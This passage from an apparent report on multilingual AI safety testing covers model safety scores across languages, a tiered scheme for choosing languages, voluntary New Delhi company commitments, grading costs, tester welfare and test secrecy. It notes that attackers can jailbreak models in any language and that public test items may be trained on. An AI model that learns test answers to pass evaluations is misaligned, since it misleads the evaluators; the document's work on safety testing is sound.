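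| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The two commercial models scored two to five points lower on safety outside English than in English, while the two open models scored 19 and 44 points lower. This is some of the most recent evidence on commercial models in languages such as Twi and Wolof, and it is fairly encouraging. But the judge model is from the same family as the top scorer and may favour its style. The governments avoided this problem in their exercise by choosing a judge unrelated to the models they tested.

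### How many languages to cover

Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 languages, by the Frontier Model Forum's count, out of more than 7,000 that people speak. The share of people left out is much smaller than that suggests, because the tests tend to include languages with many speakers. Still, no organisation could test them all in depth, and the Forum proposed tiers in July 2026:

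- **Full testing** for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of people who might misuse a model, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- **Basic testing** for additional languages.
- **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, together with targeted investment in research.

The brief concerns weapons and serious cyberattacks, but the scheme would work for other harms. Like Neyman allocation, it gives large languages more attention, but it also favours languages with more available resources, which steers testers towards those where testing is easiest and safeguards are probably strongest. The Forum partly makes up for this by treating jailbreak tests separately and asking that they cover more languages, since attackers can use any language, even one with few ordinary users.

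The scheme's protection would depend on the minimum number of hostile requests tested in each language, which the brief doesn't specify. Thirty per language would catch gross weaknesses but would probably miss a harmful answer that turns up once in a thousand requests.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies have promised to do some of this testing. At a summit in India in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several Indian firms signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to the Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, they agreed to evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but can choose the tools, benchmarks and systems themselves. They also promised to work with local organisations on "evaluations for under-represented languages". According to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026),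 they also "aspire to improve AI performance" for users around the world.

The promise is modest, and Fortune (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* says the subset to be tested is made up of under-represented languages, but in the wording that The Indian Express gives, that phrase applies only to the promise to collaborate. A company could therefore meet the testing part with French, Hindi and Japanese. Safeguards also may not improve along with capabilities and performance.

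A second commitment in the same document may be more useful. Signatories agreed to publish statistics from anonymised usage data before the next summit, in Switzerland. The stated purpose is to track AI's effect on the economy, but if companies broke the figures down by language and subject, outsiders would at last have estimates of w. OpenAI has since made a start by publishing which languages ChatGPT's users mainly use, though its data counts people, not messages. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, also published after the summit, offers advice on multilingual testing but no test results.

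Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but worry that they will become a box-ticking exercise. They cite research by Microsoft showing that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. They also argue for testing a chatbot in the setting where people will use it. If a clinic in the Philippines wants to offer reproductive health advice in Tagalog, the test should cover that subject and the local obstacles to care, as well as the language.

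### Expertise, welfare and secrecy

Good tests in neglected languages cost much more than translated ones. IMDA found grading the hardest part of its challenge because it had to recruit people who knew the language and culture, train them and cross-check their work. For dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum wants graders with both fluency and expertise, such as a virologist who reads Amharic, but few people have both.

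The allocation rule can account for cost by dividing each stratum's share of tests by the square root of the cost per test. In the three-stratum example, if a test in a low-resource language costs 25 times as much as any other, those languages would get about 8% of the tests instead of 30%, but use 69% of the money. An organisation that budgets as if all tests cost the same will run out of money long before it has tested those languages properly.

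Testing can also harm the testers, who spend their days reading threats, abuse and accounts of self-harm. *AfriGuard*'s annotators gave written consent and received more than the average daily wage in their countries, along with safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support. The researchers also had a model write the harmful prompts, partly to limit how much of this material people had to see. This method protects testers best, but it relies more on the model to imagine unfamiliar harms, which is what local people are needed for.

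The need for secrecy also makes recruiting harder. A test question about making a pathogen may contain details that would help someone make it, and each extra language can bring in another translator, translation service or grading platform that might leak it. Export laws may also bar people in some countries from seeing the material. Even harmless questions lose value once they are public, because developers may train on them. The joint exercise published its prompts, so anyone can check the work, but the next model can also learn the answers. The Forum would rather keep the questions private, replace them regularly and publish only methods and overall results, which leaves outsiders less able to check the work.

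A search for the worst failure needs more secrecy than a test of average harm because it involves hostile requests, some of which are dangerous to print. A test of average harm consists mostly of ordinary questions that are safe to publish, such as how much paracetamol a toddler can have. Testers could publish a sample of those questions with answers checked by local doctors, and keep the rest private to test the next model.
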